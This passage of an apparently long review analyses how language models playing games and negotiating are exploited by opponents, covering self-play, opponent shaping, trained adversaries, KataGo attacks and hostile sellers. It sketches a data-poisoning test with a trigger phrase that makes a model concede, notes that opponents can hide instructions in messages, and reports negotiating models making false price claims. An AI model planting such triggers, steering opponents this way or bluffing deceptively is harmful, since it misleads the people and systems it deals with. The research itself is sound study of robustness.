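| Leduc poker | 43.0 | 41.5 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 0.0 |

The researchers conclude that the models trained against experts overfitted, learning what worked in training and little else. The Tic-Tac-Toe results partly support this. Of the two models trained on Tic-Tac-Toe, the one trained against the expert scored higher in that game and much lower in Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi. But it also scored higher in Kuhn Poker, which neither had trained on, and about the same in Leduc.

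The higher score in Tic-Tac-Toe needs a further qualification because the expert used in training was also one of the two test opponents. In Kuhn Poker, the training expert was the only test opponent. The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing the game, not the effect of facing a new opponent in the same game. Testing both Tic-Tac-Toe models against weak or eccentric opponents as well would have been useful.

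The Kuhn Poker model that trained against an expert dropped to the bottom of the scale in all five other games, including a larger form of poker, and was slightly worse at Kuhn Poker than the self-play model. A likelier reason than bad play is that it stopped giving legal moves in unfamiliar games, for example by answering with a bet in Tic-Tac-Toe, since bad but legal play would probably have earned it a few points somewhere. A failure rate for invalid moves, like the one Georgousis and colleagues recorded, would settle this.

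The choice of expert may have contributed, because an expert that plays perfectly may be a poor teacher. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, every move averages zero against an opponent that mixes evenly, so training against that opponent gives no reason to prefer any move. In poker, some moves are mistakes, and an equilibrium player does punish those, but all the moves that a good player might mix between earn the same on average against it. Once the model has learned to avoid the mistakes, the remaining differences in reward are largely luck, and training on them can push the model in any direction.

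### When practice against a copy hurts

Self-play has its own weakness because the opponent always shares the player's habits. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of self-play in the video game Minecraft, where teams of two agents compete in two-minute rounds. In the Mushroom War scenario, each team harvests mushrooms in its own area and has to keep removing slime blocks so that the mushrooms grow back. In Dash & Dine, the teams grow ingredients, cook food and hand it in for points. Each team can score with only three types of food, and some opponents dig up the crops that others need.

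The player was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a harness called TactiCrafter. The system learns without any change to the model. After each round, the harness updates written notes on the team's tactics, how the game works and what the opponents seem to be doing, and adds them to later prompts. The researchers had the system play an identical copy of itself for 20 rounds in each scenario and repeated this three times. Every five rounds, they tested it against five scripted opponents.

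In Mushroom War, self-play reduced the average deficit against the scripts from 8 points to 1.8 after 15 rounds. In Dash & Dine, an average lead of 3 points became a deficit of 5.2 after 20 rounds. Each average comes from only about 15 test rounds, so the exact figures are uncertain. Oddly, the Mushroom War figure is for round 15, although practice lasted until round 20.

Schipper and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the opponent matters. In Mushroom War, a team mostly needs to divide up its work and waste no time, which helps against any opponent. In Dash & Dine, the best recipes depend on what the other team grows and destroys, so tactics that work for a team against a copy of itself may fail against a different opponent.

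Another of their experiments only partly supports this explanation. The system played the same scripted opponent for five rounds and then met either that opponent again or a different one. The Dash & Dine results fit the explanation, as the system finished an average of 2.7 points ahead against the same opponent and 2.0 behind against a new one, and its win rate fell from 60% to 44%. But in Mushroom War, where changing the opponent supposedly mattered less, the average result fell by almost as much, from 0.3 points ahead to 3.7 behind, though the win rate was 33% in both cases.

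The starting scores suggest another reason. The system was losing Mushroom War heavily before it practised, so it probably had basic mistakes that it could have found by playing any opponent. In Dash & Dine, it was already beating the scripts, so its results had more room to get worse.

Because the learning consists of notes, a tester could tell these explanations apart fairly easily by deleting the notes on opponents and tactics and keeping those on how the game works. If the problem is out-of-date information about the opponent, this should restore the earlier level of play. A tester has no similarly easy method for a model like Qwen3-4B, whose training changed its weights.

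### Specializing too much and learning too little

Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained three versions of a neural network much smaller than a language model to play Big 2, a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. One version trained against its current self, another against earlier saved versions of itself, and the third only against Smart, a fixed program that follows sensible rules. Each version then played 1,000 games against each of three types of program, with the program filling the other three seats. A player no better than its opponents would win 25% of these games.

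| Training opponent | Wins against random play | Wins against a simple greedy program | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Earlier versions of itself | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The third version did worst against all three opponents, including Smart. If it had overfitted to Smart, it should have done best against Smart and worse against the others. Patwa suggests that Smart kept steering games into the same few situations, so the network saw too little of the game. A player that trains against its current self faces an opponent that improves with it and keeps exposing its mistakes.

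A simpler explanation may be the amount of data. Each version trained on the same number of games, but the network controlled all four seats in self-play and only one against Smart, so self-play gave it about four times as many moves to learn from. A fair comparison would give each version the same number of moves. The results also come from a single training run for each version, and Patwa advises caution about small differences.

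The Big 2 result resembles the Kuhn Poker result, where the model trained against an expert did slightly worse than the self-play model, even against that expert. In both games, the player seems to have learned too little. The Tic-Tac-Toe model did better against the opponents that included its teacher and worse in several other games, which is closer to real overfitting. A player that has learned too little needs more data or an opponent that exposes more of its mistakes, while one that has specialized needs more varied opponents. Testers should include the training opponent in the test to tell which problem a player has.

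Training against more varied opponents doesn't always help, at least when training is short. Patwa repeated the comparison with another learning method, which estimates how many points each move will earn. This time, the player trained against earlier versions of itself did worst against all three programs, and the one trained against its current version again did best. A player has already learned to exploit the mistakes its older versions make, so it may learn little from playing them.

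How much a player gains from self-play therefore depends on what the practice has in common with later games. Self-play helps when the player can learn basic skills that work against any opponent, and when a copy of the player exploits its current mistakes. If success depends on predicting the opponent, self-play hurts a player that has seen only its own habits. This account fits the results but remains untested, because neither *MARSHAL* nor *PillagerBench* varied one of these conditions while holding the others fixed.

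### Opponents that steer what a player learns

The opponents described so far either tried to win the current game or followed their rules. In opponent shaping, a player also tries to influence what the other player learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested this with gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from 2024. Two copies of the model played repeated games, both trained by reinforcement learning.

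One copy is an ordinary learner. Its prompt describes the game and gives the previous round's moves, and training updates it after every episode of 20 rounds. The other copy is the shaper. Its prompt also includes a running count of how often each combination of moves has occurred since the first episode. Training updates the shaper only after five episodes, to increase its total points across all of them. A move that loses the shaper points early on can therefore raise its total if it changes how the learner plays later. The shaper has no access to the learner's internal numbers and no control over its training.

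For comparison, the researchers also trained pairs of ordinary learners. After training, each pair played 100 games. These are the average points per round:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
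| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The two averages imply that the learner cooperated while the shaper defected in about 96% of rounds. The learner could have scored at least 1 point per round, instead of 0.10, by defecting every round.

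It is surprising that reinforcement learning led a player to this result. At the start of training, both players often cooperated. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and slowly reduced it further. By then the learner probably defected so rarely that it had little chance to discover that defecting had a higher payoff. If the shaper had always defected, the learner would have had plenty of evidence that defecting was better. So the order in which a player meets different kinds of behavior can matter, as well as how much of the training data each kind makes up.

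The result for matching pennies shows why testers should look beyond action frequencies. In this game, each player chooses heads or tails, and the shaper wins if the choices match. After training, both players chose heads in about half of the rounds and both chose tails in the other half. The learner therefore played each side about as often as it would in equilibrium, but it lost almost every round, apparently because the shaper could predict its moves from earlier rounds. Since the value of the game is zero, the learner's exploitability was close to the maximum of 1 point per round.

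Shaping does not always make the other player choose badly. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and going straight pays off only if the other swerves. The learner ended up swerving, which is a best response to a shaper that goes straight, so the shaper had steered play to the equilibrium that favoured it. In the Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hare, but with a shaper the players consistently hunted stag and both gained. When the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 (last row of the table), the shaper taught the learner to cooperate.

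Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the extra information in the shaper's prompt was enough to produce these results. They gave one of two ordinary learners a similar count of past moves, but reset it after each episode. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and matching pennies, this made no real difference. In Chicken, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 points and its opponent 1.38. The advantage reversed when the researchers changed the opponent's action labels from S and G to N and M, with the better-informed player getting 1 point and its opponent 3.

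The labels had changed how often the untrained opponent swerved, and that initial rate determined which equilibrium the pair reached. Labels can therefore affect what a model learns during training as well as how it plays afterward, and a test that swaps labels only after training would miss the effect on learning. Within each game, the shaper scored about the same regardless of its opponent's starting habits. It averaged between 2.95 and 3.00 points in Chicken against learners that at first swerved about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and between 3.95 and 3.99 in the Prisoner's Dilemma against learners whose starting habits varied similarly.

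These effects are large, but the conditions favoured the shaper. It played the same learner repeatedly while the learner was training, and the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game. The learner was a very small model that answered with a single token, which left it no room to reason. A deployed model that does not learn from its matches can't be steered this way, although an opponent may still exploit its existing habits. The risk is greater for a model whose developer keeps training it on records of its own interactions.

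The experiment also tested each learner only with the shaper that had trained alongside it. To find out whether the bad habit carries over to other opponents, games and labels, a tester could have the learner play the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat and an opponent that always defects, then try other games and new labels. Training another learner against a frozen copy of the finished shaper would show whether the gradual change in the shaper's behavior was needed to produce the habit.

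Poisoning, or planting misleading records in a model's training data, is a more direct way to influence the model. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper could influence the data only through its own moves, so their results do not show how many planted records are needed to change a model's play. A tester could measure this by replacing, say, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of a set of game records with games in which the winner always gives in after a particular phrase. The tester would train one model on each altered set and one on the original records, then test all four in games with and without the phrase. A poisoned model can play normally until the phrase appears, so ordinary matches might not reveal the damage.

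## Opponents that exploit a player through their moves

How much an opponent can exploit a player's habits depends on how much information it has about the player. A scripted opponent has none, while an adaptive opponent gathers it from the player's moves during the match. A trained adversary gathers it beforehand by playing against a program that imitates the player or, in the most demanding test, against the player itself.

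### Scripted opponents

A scripted opponent tests how a player responds to one particular pattern of play. Akata and colleagues used several such opponents in ten-round games with GPT-4, a 2023 model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first round. The result held when the researchers changed the order and names of the options, or replaced points with dollars or coins.

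This was the most profitable response to the script's defection in round 1, even though it looks like a flaw. With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates in round 1 and then always defects gets 1 point followed by nine payoffs of 6, for a total of 55. Cooperating throughout would earn 37. If the opponent instead defects in round 1 and then copies the player's last move, as tit-for-tat does, the unforgiving player gets 1 point, then 6, then 2 in each of the remaining eight rounds, for a total of 23. Cooperating throughout still earns 37. The same habit therefore gains 18 points against one opponent and loses 14 against the other, and the player can't tell the two apart until round 3. Testing a player against a script that never retaliates can show that the player has this habit, but not how many points it could lose against other opponents.

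GPT-4's play also depended on how the prompt described the opponent. When Akata and colleagues described the opponent's script in advance, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points. When they instead mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3.

Another of their scripts exposed a clearer mistake. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to do something together but prefer different activities. Each player gets the largest payoff when both choose that player's favourite, a smaller one when both choose the other's favourite, and nothing when they choose differently. People who play this game repeatedly tend to take turns, so the script alternated between the two activities, but GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite. Over ten rounds against this script, always choosing the favourite earns five large payoffs, while taking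 turns earns the same five plus five smaller ones.

GPT-4 could recognize the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the script's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when they presented the game as one between two other players. When it had to predict the script's move before each of its own, it began taking turns in round 6.

Huang and colleagues placed one fixed player in a group of ten, with language-model agents in the other nine seats. In Divide the Dollar, the fixed player claimed 91 of the 100 gold pieces in every round, and the agents lowered their claims. They could get something only if each claimed a single piece. Once the other eight agents are each claiming one piece, claiming one is a best response for the ninth, because claiming two would bring the total to 101 and leave everyone with nothing. A stubborn opponent can therefore take most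 of the gold even if the other players make no mistakes.

In the Public Goods game, the fixed player was a free-rider who contributed nothing. In the standard version, contributions are doubled and split equally among all ten players, so a player gets back only a fifth of each token they contribute. The other nine players still raised their contributions, and Huang and colleagues conclude that they were making up for the missing share. But GPT-3.5 also contributed more over the rounds of the ordinary game, which had no free-rider. Showing that the free-rider had any effect would require comparing the two increases.

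The researchers also told GPT-4o how its opponents would play in the game of guessing two thirds of the average. When told that the others would always choose 0, the equilibrium, GPT-4o chose 0 from the first round. When told only that they were smart, it reached 0 within a few rounds. When told that they were stupid and would choose at random, it made choices that looked random too, and failed to work out that the best guess was about 33.

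Scripts need few resources, and any tester can repeat the same test on a new model. But they reveal only the weaknesses that testers thought to test for, and a script that happens to suit a player's habits can make the player look better than it is.

### Opponents that adapt during the match

Two of Georgousis and colleagues' scripts were slightly adaptive, since they replied to the model's latest or most frequent move. A more capable adaptive opponent learns what to look for in a player's moves. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program to find an opponent's weaknesses from the record of their earlier hands together. The program practised against strong versions of itself, older versions, and hand-written players with typical faults, such as betting too aggressively or too cautiously.

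The program, which remembers earlier hands, won about 1 big blind per hand against hand-written players in Leduc poker, compared with about 0.5 for a similar program without that memory. (The big blind is a forced bet that serves as the unit for winnings.) In Kuhn poker, the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03. The advantage in Leduc poker was similar against flawed players that the program had not faced in training.

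Murgoci and colleagues also hid the record of earlier hands from the finished program, which cut its winnings by roughly half. A tester could run the same comparison against a language model. If an opponent wins much more with the record than without it, it must be learning something useful from the player's past moves. But their flawed players never changed strategy, while a language model that reads the record may change its play in response. An adaptive opponent may also need many hands to detect a weakness, and it could miss weaknesses unlike those in its training.

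Language models can also serve as adaptive opponents, but they may not make good use of what they see. In *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), seven models from 2025 and 2026 played no-limit Texas Hold'em at one table for 50 sessions of 20 hands, and could update their own notes after each hand. A separate experiment with ten pairs of sessions tested whether notes from an earlier session helped. With the notes, GPT-5.4 did about 115 chips better per session, Kimi K2 did 109 worse and Claude Opus 4.6 did 43 worse, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The players' aliases changed between sessions, so old notes about a particular player may have pointed to the wrong one.

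The main tournament illustrates how much a result can depend on the other players. Claude Opus 4.6 won 15,730 chips over 50 sessions, or about 315 per session. The standard deviation was 715 chips per session, which gives a standard error of about 100, so this was probably not luck. Grok 4 came second with 74 chips per session and a standard error of 64, which could well have been luck. Kimi K2 alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the losing players' total losses. Claude's winnings are evidence that it could beat this group, but they don't show that it would be hard for a specialist to exploit.

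### Adversaries trained on an imitation

An adversary that practises in advance can try far more plans than one match allows. But practising against a language model is slow, so some testers first build a faster imitation of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, adapted a method that Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan had used on people in 2020, and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024 or earlier.

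In their first task, the model plays a space explorer who visits planet X or planet Y in each of 100 rounds and finds either gold or nothing. The researchers began by recording 200 games per model, or 100 for GPT-4, in which each planet had a 25% chance of yielding gold on each visit.

Next, the researchers trained a separate recurrent neural network to predict each model's next choice. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a set of numbers that summarizes the earlier steps. These networks used the model's last choice, the reward for it and the latest feedback.

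The third step was to train an adversary against this imitation by reinforcement learning. In each round, the adversary assigned a reward to X, Y, both or neither, and it earned a point whenever the imitation chose X. It had access to the imitation's internal state, which helped it predict the imitation's next choice.

Finally, the researchers set the adversary against the real model. The imitation no longer made choices, but it followed the real model's choices so that the adversary could keep reading the imitation's internal state.

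Each planet had to pay out exactly 25 times in the 100 rounds, so the adversary could not simply make Y worthless. It usually let X pay often at the start, until the model preferred X. It then used up Y's rewards in rounds when the model was unlikely to go there, and let X pay now and then to maintain the preference. These are the shares of rounds in which each model chose X:

| Model | Without the adversary | With the adversary |
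|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 tended to settle on one planet early in each game and stay there, so their starting figures are averages over games spent mostly on X and games spent mostly on Y. With these models, the adversary mainly had to influence which planet they settled on. A simple script that rewarded choosing X in the first few rounds might have achieved much of the same effect, and comparing it with the adversary would show how much the adversary's training added. GPT-3.5 was harder to steer because it began switching once X's rewards ran out.

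An adversary can steer a player without making it lose. X paid exactly 25 times, so a model that always chose X would have earned 25 rewards. A model that chose at random would expect the same number, half of the 50 rewards on the two planets. In the original games without the adversary, every way of choosing also averaged 25. With the adversary, Gemini-1.5 chose Y in about 6 rounds, so its average must lie between 19, if every visit to Y missed a reward on X, and 31, if every visit earned a reward that X would not have paid. GPT-3.5 chose Y in about a third of the rounds, so based on that share alone, its average could be much further from 25 in either direction.

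Settling on X wasn't clearly unreasonable either. According to the prompt, the probability of finding gold on each planet was unknown at first, but the model could learn from its visits. If X yields gold several times in a row, there is good reason to prefer it, unless someone might be rigging the results. The experiment does show that the models were predictable enough for an adversary to control most of their choices. That would be harmful if the adversary profited from the choice, for example if X were a seller's most overpriced product.

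### The trust game

In Zhang and colleagues' second task, both players could earn units. A language model played the investor and an adversary played the trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor received 20 units and decided how many to send to the trustee. The amount sent was tripled, and the trustee could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' earnings equal. Each model played 50 games against each adversary.

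The selfish adversary earned 377 units from GPT-3.5, compared with 273 from people in the 2020 experiment. Against Gemini-1.5 it earned 205, less than Gemini-1.5's own 224. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that the adversary ended with less than they did.

An investor that never invests keeps 200 units, so Gemini-1.5 made a small profit by finishing with 224. Because investments are tripled, each unit invested adds two units to the players' joint earnings. Their total of 429 therefore means that Gemini-1.5 invested about 115 units over the game. These became about 344, of which the adversary returned 40%.

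The tripling created much of the adversary's 377 units, so not all of that money was GPT-3.5's loss. If GPT-3.5 had invested everything in every round, it would have ended with 223 units, more than the 200 it started with. It would have finished below 200 only if it invested less than about 19 units per round on average. That seems likely, but the adversary's earnings alone don't prove it. A tester should report both what the adversary won and what the player lost compared with a safe strategy.

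With the fair adversary, people invested heavily and both sides earned a lot. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 gradually cut their investments even when it returned moderate amounts, so both sides earned little. The caution that protected these models from the selfish adversary lost them money with the fair one, and testing with only the selfish adversary would have hidden this weakness.

The selfish adversary's poor results against three of the models may also be due as much to the imitations as to the models themselves. Zhang and colleagues trained the imitations on games with a trustee that picked one of the five possible repayments at random. Such a trustee returns everything five times in a row with a probability of one in 3,125. The 200 recorded games for each model contain only 1,200 runs of five rounds, so the training data probably don't show how the model reacts to a partner that builds up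 trust. An adversary trained on the imitation therefore can't learn whether betraying that trust would increase its winnings. The tester could record the model's games against the finished adversary, add them to the imitation's training data and train a new adversary, repeating this until the adversary's winnings stop rising.

### Adversaries trained against the player itself

Training an adversary against the real player avoids the imitation's errors. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. The adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though they did not play Go well by ordinary standards. Their most effective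 method was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger in time. Human experts learned to beat the program the same way without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this weakness: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some of these protected against known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. Testing a defence only against the old adversary can therefore make a player seem more robust than it is.

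Dewey and colleagues used the same general approach to measure how exploitable Solly, their Liar's Poker program, was. They froze Solly so that it stopped learning, then trained small neural networks to win as much as possible against it. A frozen opponent is easier to learn to beat because a plan's success rate against it stays the same. The researchers trained a separate adversary for each position in the bidding order, for a million steps each. Every 5,000 steps, they measured each adversary's average winnings over 1,000 hands, and reported the mean of the last ten measurements.

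Repeating this at different stages of Solly's training showed how its weaknesses changed. In the three-player game, a player who won every hand by bidding would earn 2 units per hand. The adversaries earned about 1 unit per hand against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later versions, with no material difference between positions. Self-play had therefore removed much, but not all, of what the adversaries could exploit.

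Doing the same to a language model would take far more time and computation. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took 10 to 40 seconds per move in Liar's Poker. At that speed, an adversary playing one game at a time would need between 116 and 463 days for a million practice steps, if each step needed one reply. Running many games at once would shorten the wait, but a million decisions would still use about 1.4 billion reasoning tokens at o3's average of 1,383 per decision. Practicing against an imitation of the model is therefore attractive despite the imitation's errors, at least for the early stages of training.

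The matches between Solly and language models suggest that an adversary might exploit the information in a model's bids. GPT-4.1 and o3 chose their bids by estimating probabilities and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing, so their bids revealed a lot about their hands. When two copies of o3 played at a table with Solly, one copy won 15 points per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues think the winning copy profited from what the other copy's bids revealed. They also read o3's reasoning and found that it did not use the history of the game to look for weaknesses, so the winning copy probably gained this advantage without planning to exploit the other.

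Solly could not learn to use this information either, because it plays the same strategy against everyone. Its results against o3 are therefore weak evidence of how o3 would do against an adversary trained to read o3's bids.

Dewey and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, in the two-player game. All lost to Solly when they played without help. The researchers then showed them, at each decision, how likely Solly itself would be to choose each action. Most models improved, and some came out ahead. The models also used fewer tokens in most cases. GPT-5.4's reasoning fell from 4,049 to 932 tokens per decision.

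Models that followed the advice exactly should have matched Solly, so those that beat it must have added something useful or been lucky. But the advice also described how Solly plays. A tester could separate the benefit of good general advice from the benefit of knowing the opponent by having the same models play a different strong program with the same advice.

### Whether solver tools make a poker player safer

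A model can also get help from a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium strategies. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They first trained it on examples of expert reasoning that included solver calls, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the solver's action, using the tool properly and giving its answer in the right format.

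They compared it with other models from 2024 and 2025 in two-player Leduc poker and Limit Texas Hold'em, a larger game with fixed bet sizes. Each pair played 50 games, then replayed the same deals with seats swapped, which reduces the effect of lucky cards. The opponents included DQN, a general reinforcement-learning program, and CFR+, which approaches an equilibrium by playing itself and shifting towards actions that would have earned more. In Limit Hold'em, DeepCFR, a version that uses neural networks, replaced CFR+. The table shows the chips each model won or lost over the 100 games.

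| Player | Leduc, against DQN | Leduc, against CFR+ | Limit Hold'em, against DQN | Limit Hold'em, against DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −93 | −68.5 | −188 | −101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned without a solver tool | −64.5 | −34 | −82.5 | −70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a solver tool | +18 | −3 | +63 | −5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +60.5 | −24 | 0 | −205 |
| GPT-4o | +53 | −8 | −45.5 | −167 |
| o4-mini | +20 | −8 | +111 | −117 |

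Without the tool, even a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on expert reasoning and solver feedback lost clearly to the equilibrium programs, but the same model almost broke even when it had the tool. A single game of Limit Hold'em can be worth up to 99 chips, so a loss of 5 chips over 100 games is practically a draw, and small differences elsewhere in the table may be luck.

Two players who both follow near-equilibrium advice should also roughly draw. The result mainly shows that the model called the solver reliably and followed its recommendations. Dai and colleagues attribute the remaining losses to occasional errors in calling the tool.

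Equilibrium play is safe, but it can win less against weaker opponents because it is not designed to take as much as possible from them. In Leduc poker, GPT-4.1-mini won over three times as much from DQN as the model with the solver did, and in Limit Hold'em o4-mini won almost twice as much, though these models may have been lucky.

None of the programs in the table was trained to exploit a particular language model. CFR+ gains from a model's mistakes, but it doesn't steer games towards situations where that model makes them, so it is a less severe test than an adversary trained against the model would be. Using a solver limits the model's losses in two-player poker only as long as the model plays the solver's moves. An adversary that practised against the tool-using model might, for example, learn which betting sequences cause the tool call to fail and steer games towards them.

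### Exploitability figures in six-player poker

With more than two players, even an equilibrium strategy offers no such guarantee. This makes it hard to interpret the exploitability figures in *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (Xia, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares a very small Qwen model, fine-tuned to value the long-term effects of its actions, with other players over 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. The table gives exploitability and winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with the winnings converted from big blinds per 100 hands.

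| Player | Average winnings | Reported exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues' model | +158 | 5.2 |
| CFR | +12 | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −54 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −68 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | −82 | 12.5 |

The three language models without special training lost about five to seven times as much per hand as their reported exploitability. If exploitability meant the most any group of opponents could win from a player, only luck could explain losses this large. Luck may well have contributed, since a few very large pots can affect an average over 10,000 hands.

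The mismatch would not be surprising if the figures instead measure how much one player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. That gain does not limit how much a player could lose at a table of different players, such as the mixed tables in this experiment.

The figures therefore don't show that GPT-4o would lose at most 12.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or that Xia and colleagues' model is safe against opponents who work together. Comparing them with two-player exploitability would also be misleading. A more direct test would freeze one player, train an adversary for another seat, and report the frozen player's losses with several groups of players in the remaining four seats.

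## Opponents that apply pressure in conversation

Negotiators can exploit each other through messages as well as offers, whereas poker players can use only bets and folds. A message can change what a player does without changing any payoff. A buyer may open with a very low price to try to pull later offers towards it, a tactic known as anchoring. A seller may plead hardship, threaten to leave or claim that the goods have won an award. If the player is a language model, the opponent can also hide instructions in a message, because the model reads its user's instructions and the opponent's messages as one piece of text.

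A player can't protect itself by ignoring everything the other side writes, because some messages are informative. A seller's refusal carries some information about the prices they will accept, while an insult carries little or none. Other messages are harder to judge, such as a seller's claim that $30 is the lowest possible price, which may be a bluff.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) tested GPT-4 and other models of its time, and found that agents could raise their own payoffs significantly by insulting the other side or pretending to be desperate. The models were also prone to anchoring. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports strong anchoring in newer frontier models too, from wording as well as numbers.

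### The bargaining range

In a simple sale, the buyer has a budget and the seller has a cost, and neither knows the other's limit. The gap between the cost and the budget is the bargaining range. Any price inside it leaves both better off than no deal, and the price determines how they divide the gain. The buyer's share is the budget minus the price, divided by the budget minus the cost.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give the example of a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer can spend up to $56 and the bottle cost the seller $23.24, so they are bargaining over a range of $32.76. The buyer gets 79% of that range at a price of $30, which is $26 below its limit, and none of it at $56.

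Two versions of the same model, Qwen3-30B, reached these two prices. The original version opened with $50. When the seller asked for $60, it offered $56 and revealed that this was its maximum. The version that Liu and colleagues had trained to negotiate opened with $10, went up to $25 and then $30, and bought the bottle.

The seller was the same model with the same cost in both conversations, but it first replied with $60 after an opening offer of $50 and with $30 after an opening offer of $10. This is consistent with anchoring, but one pair of conversations is weak evidence because the seller's replies are partly random. Both sides also made false claims, which the training did nothing to discourage. The seller wrote that it could not go below $30, though its cost was well below that, and the trained buyer said $30 was the most it could pay when it had another $26.

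Anchoring can harm a seller as easily as a buyer. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares people with small OpenAI models in a sale where the seller's limit was $225,000. People settled on $230,000, the middle of the range, which implies a buyer's limit of $235,000. All the model buyers opened at $225,000. This was a stronger opening than that of the human buyers, who started near the middle, because no seller could accept less, though the paper calls it a failure to assert value. With GPT-4.1-nano, the final price was $228,500, which gives the buyer 65% of the range. Model sellers using GPT-4.1-nano or GPT-4.1-mini made a clearer mistake, often revealing their lowest price early, against their instructions.

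### Training a buyer against a rule-bound seller

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model from 2025, to buy products from a data set of Amazon listings. They used 802 products for training and kept 128 for testing. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model. A program checked each of its replies and blocked any sale below cost, so the buyer could not learn to profit from the seller's arithmetic mistakes. Each side could send six messages.

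After each negotiation, the buyer received a reward *R* based on its budget *B*, the seller's cost *C* and the final price *P*:

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

The reward is the buyer's share of the bargaining range, so it is 1 if the price equals the cost and 0 if the price equals the budget or there is no deal. Offering more than the budget or breaking the required format ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

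For some products the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, and the buyer should walk away. The seller never accepts less than its cost, so a buyer who purchases anyway overpays by at least the gap between cost and budget. Because the researchers cut off rewards below −1, every such purchase gets exactly −1, although Liu and colleagues describe the formula as giving a graded penalty between −1 and 0.

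In each training step, the model negotiated over 64 products, eight times each. Training then favoured the attempts that had earned more than the others for the same product. The model completed some 30,000 negotiations over about 60 steps.

In the first 12 steps, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. By step 20, its offers were so low that many negotiations ended without a deal. It then raised them somewhat and closed more deals. After step 30, its opening offers fell again, but it still reached a deal in about 90% of cases.

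Liu and colleagues attribute the last change to persuasion. The buyer may instead have learned to time its concessions better, which it could do with numbers alone. A tester could check this by giving the seller the trained buyer's offers without the words. If the seller still accepted as often, persuasion would not be the explanation.

### Hostile sellers

In the main tests, each buyer negotiated four times over each of the 128 unseen products. The seller was again the untrained Qwen model, at first with neutral instructions. The researchers then gave it three hostile personas, adding a short paragraph to its prompt for each. The begging seller acts sad and desperate and pleads for a better deal in every message. The insulting seller uses abuse and threats to intimidate the buyer. The unyielding seller praises its own position and refuses almost every offer. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 with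 high reasoning replaced Qwen as the seller.

These are the average rewards, with GPT-5.4 also using high reasoning as a buyer:

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding | GPT-5.4 as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 | 0.408 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 | −0.274 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 | 0.182 |
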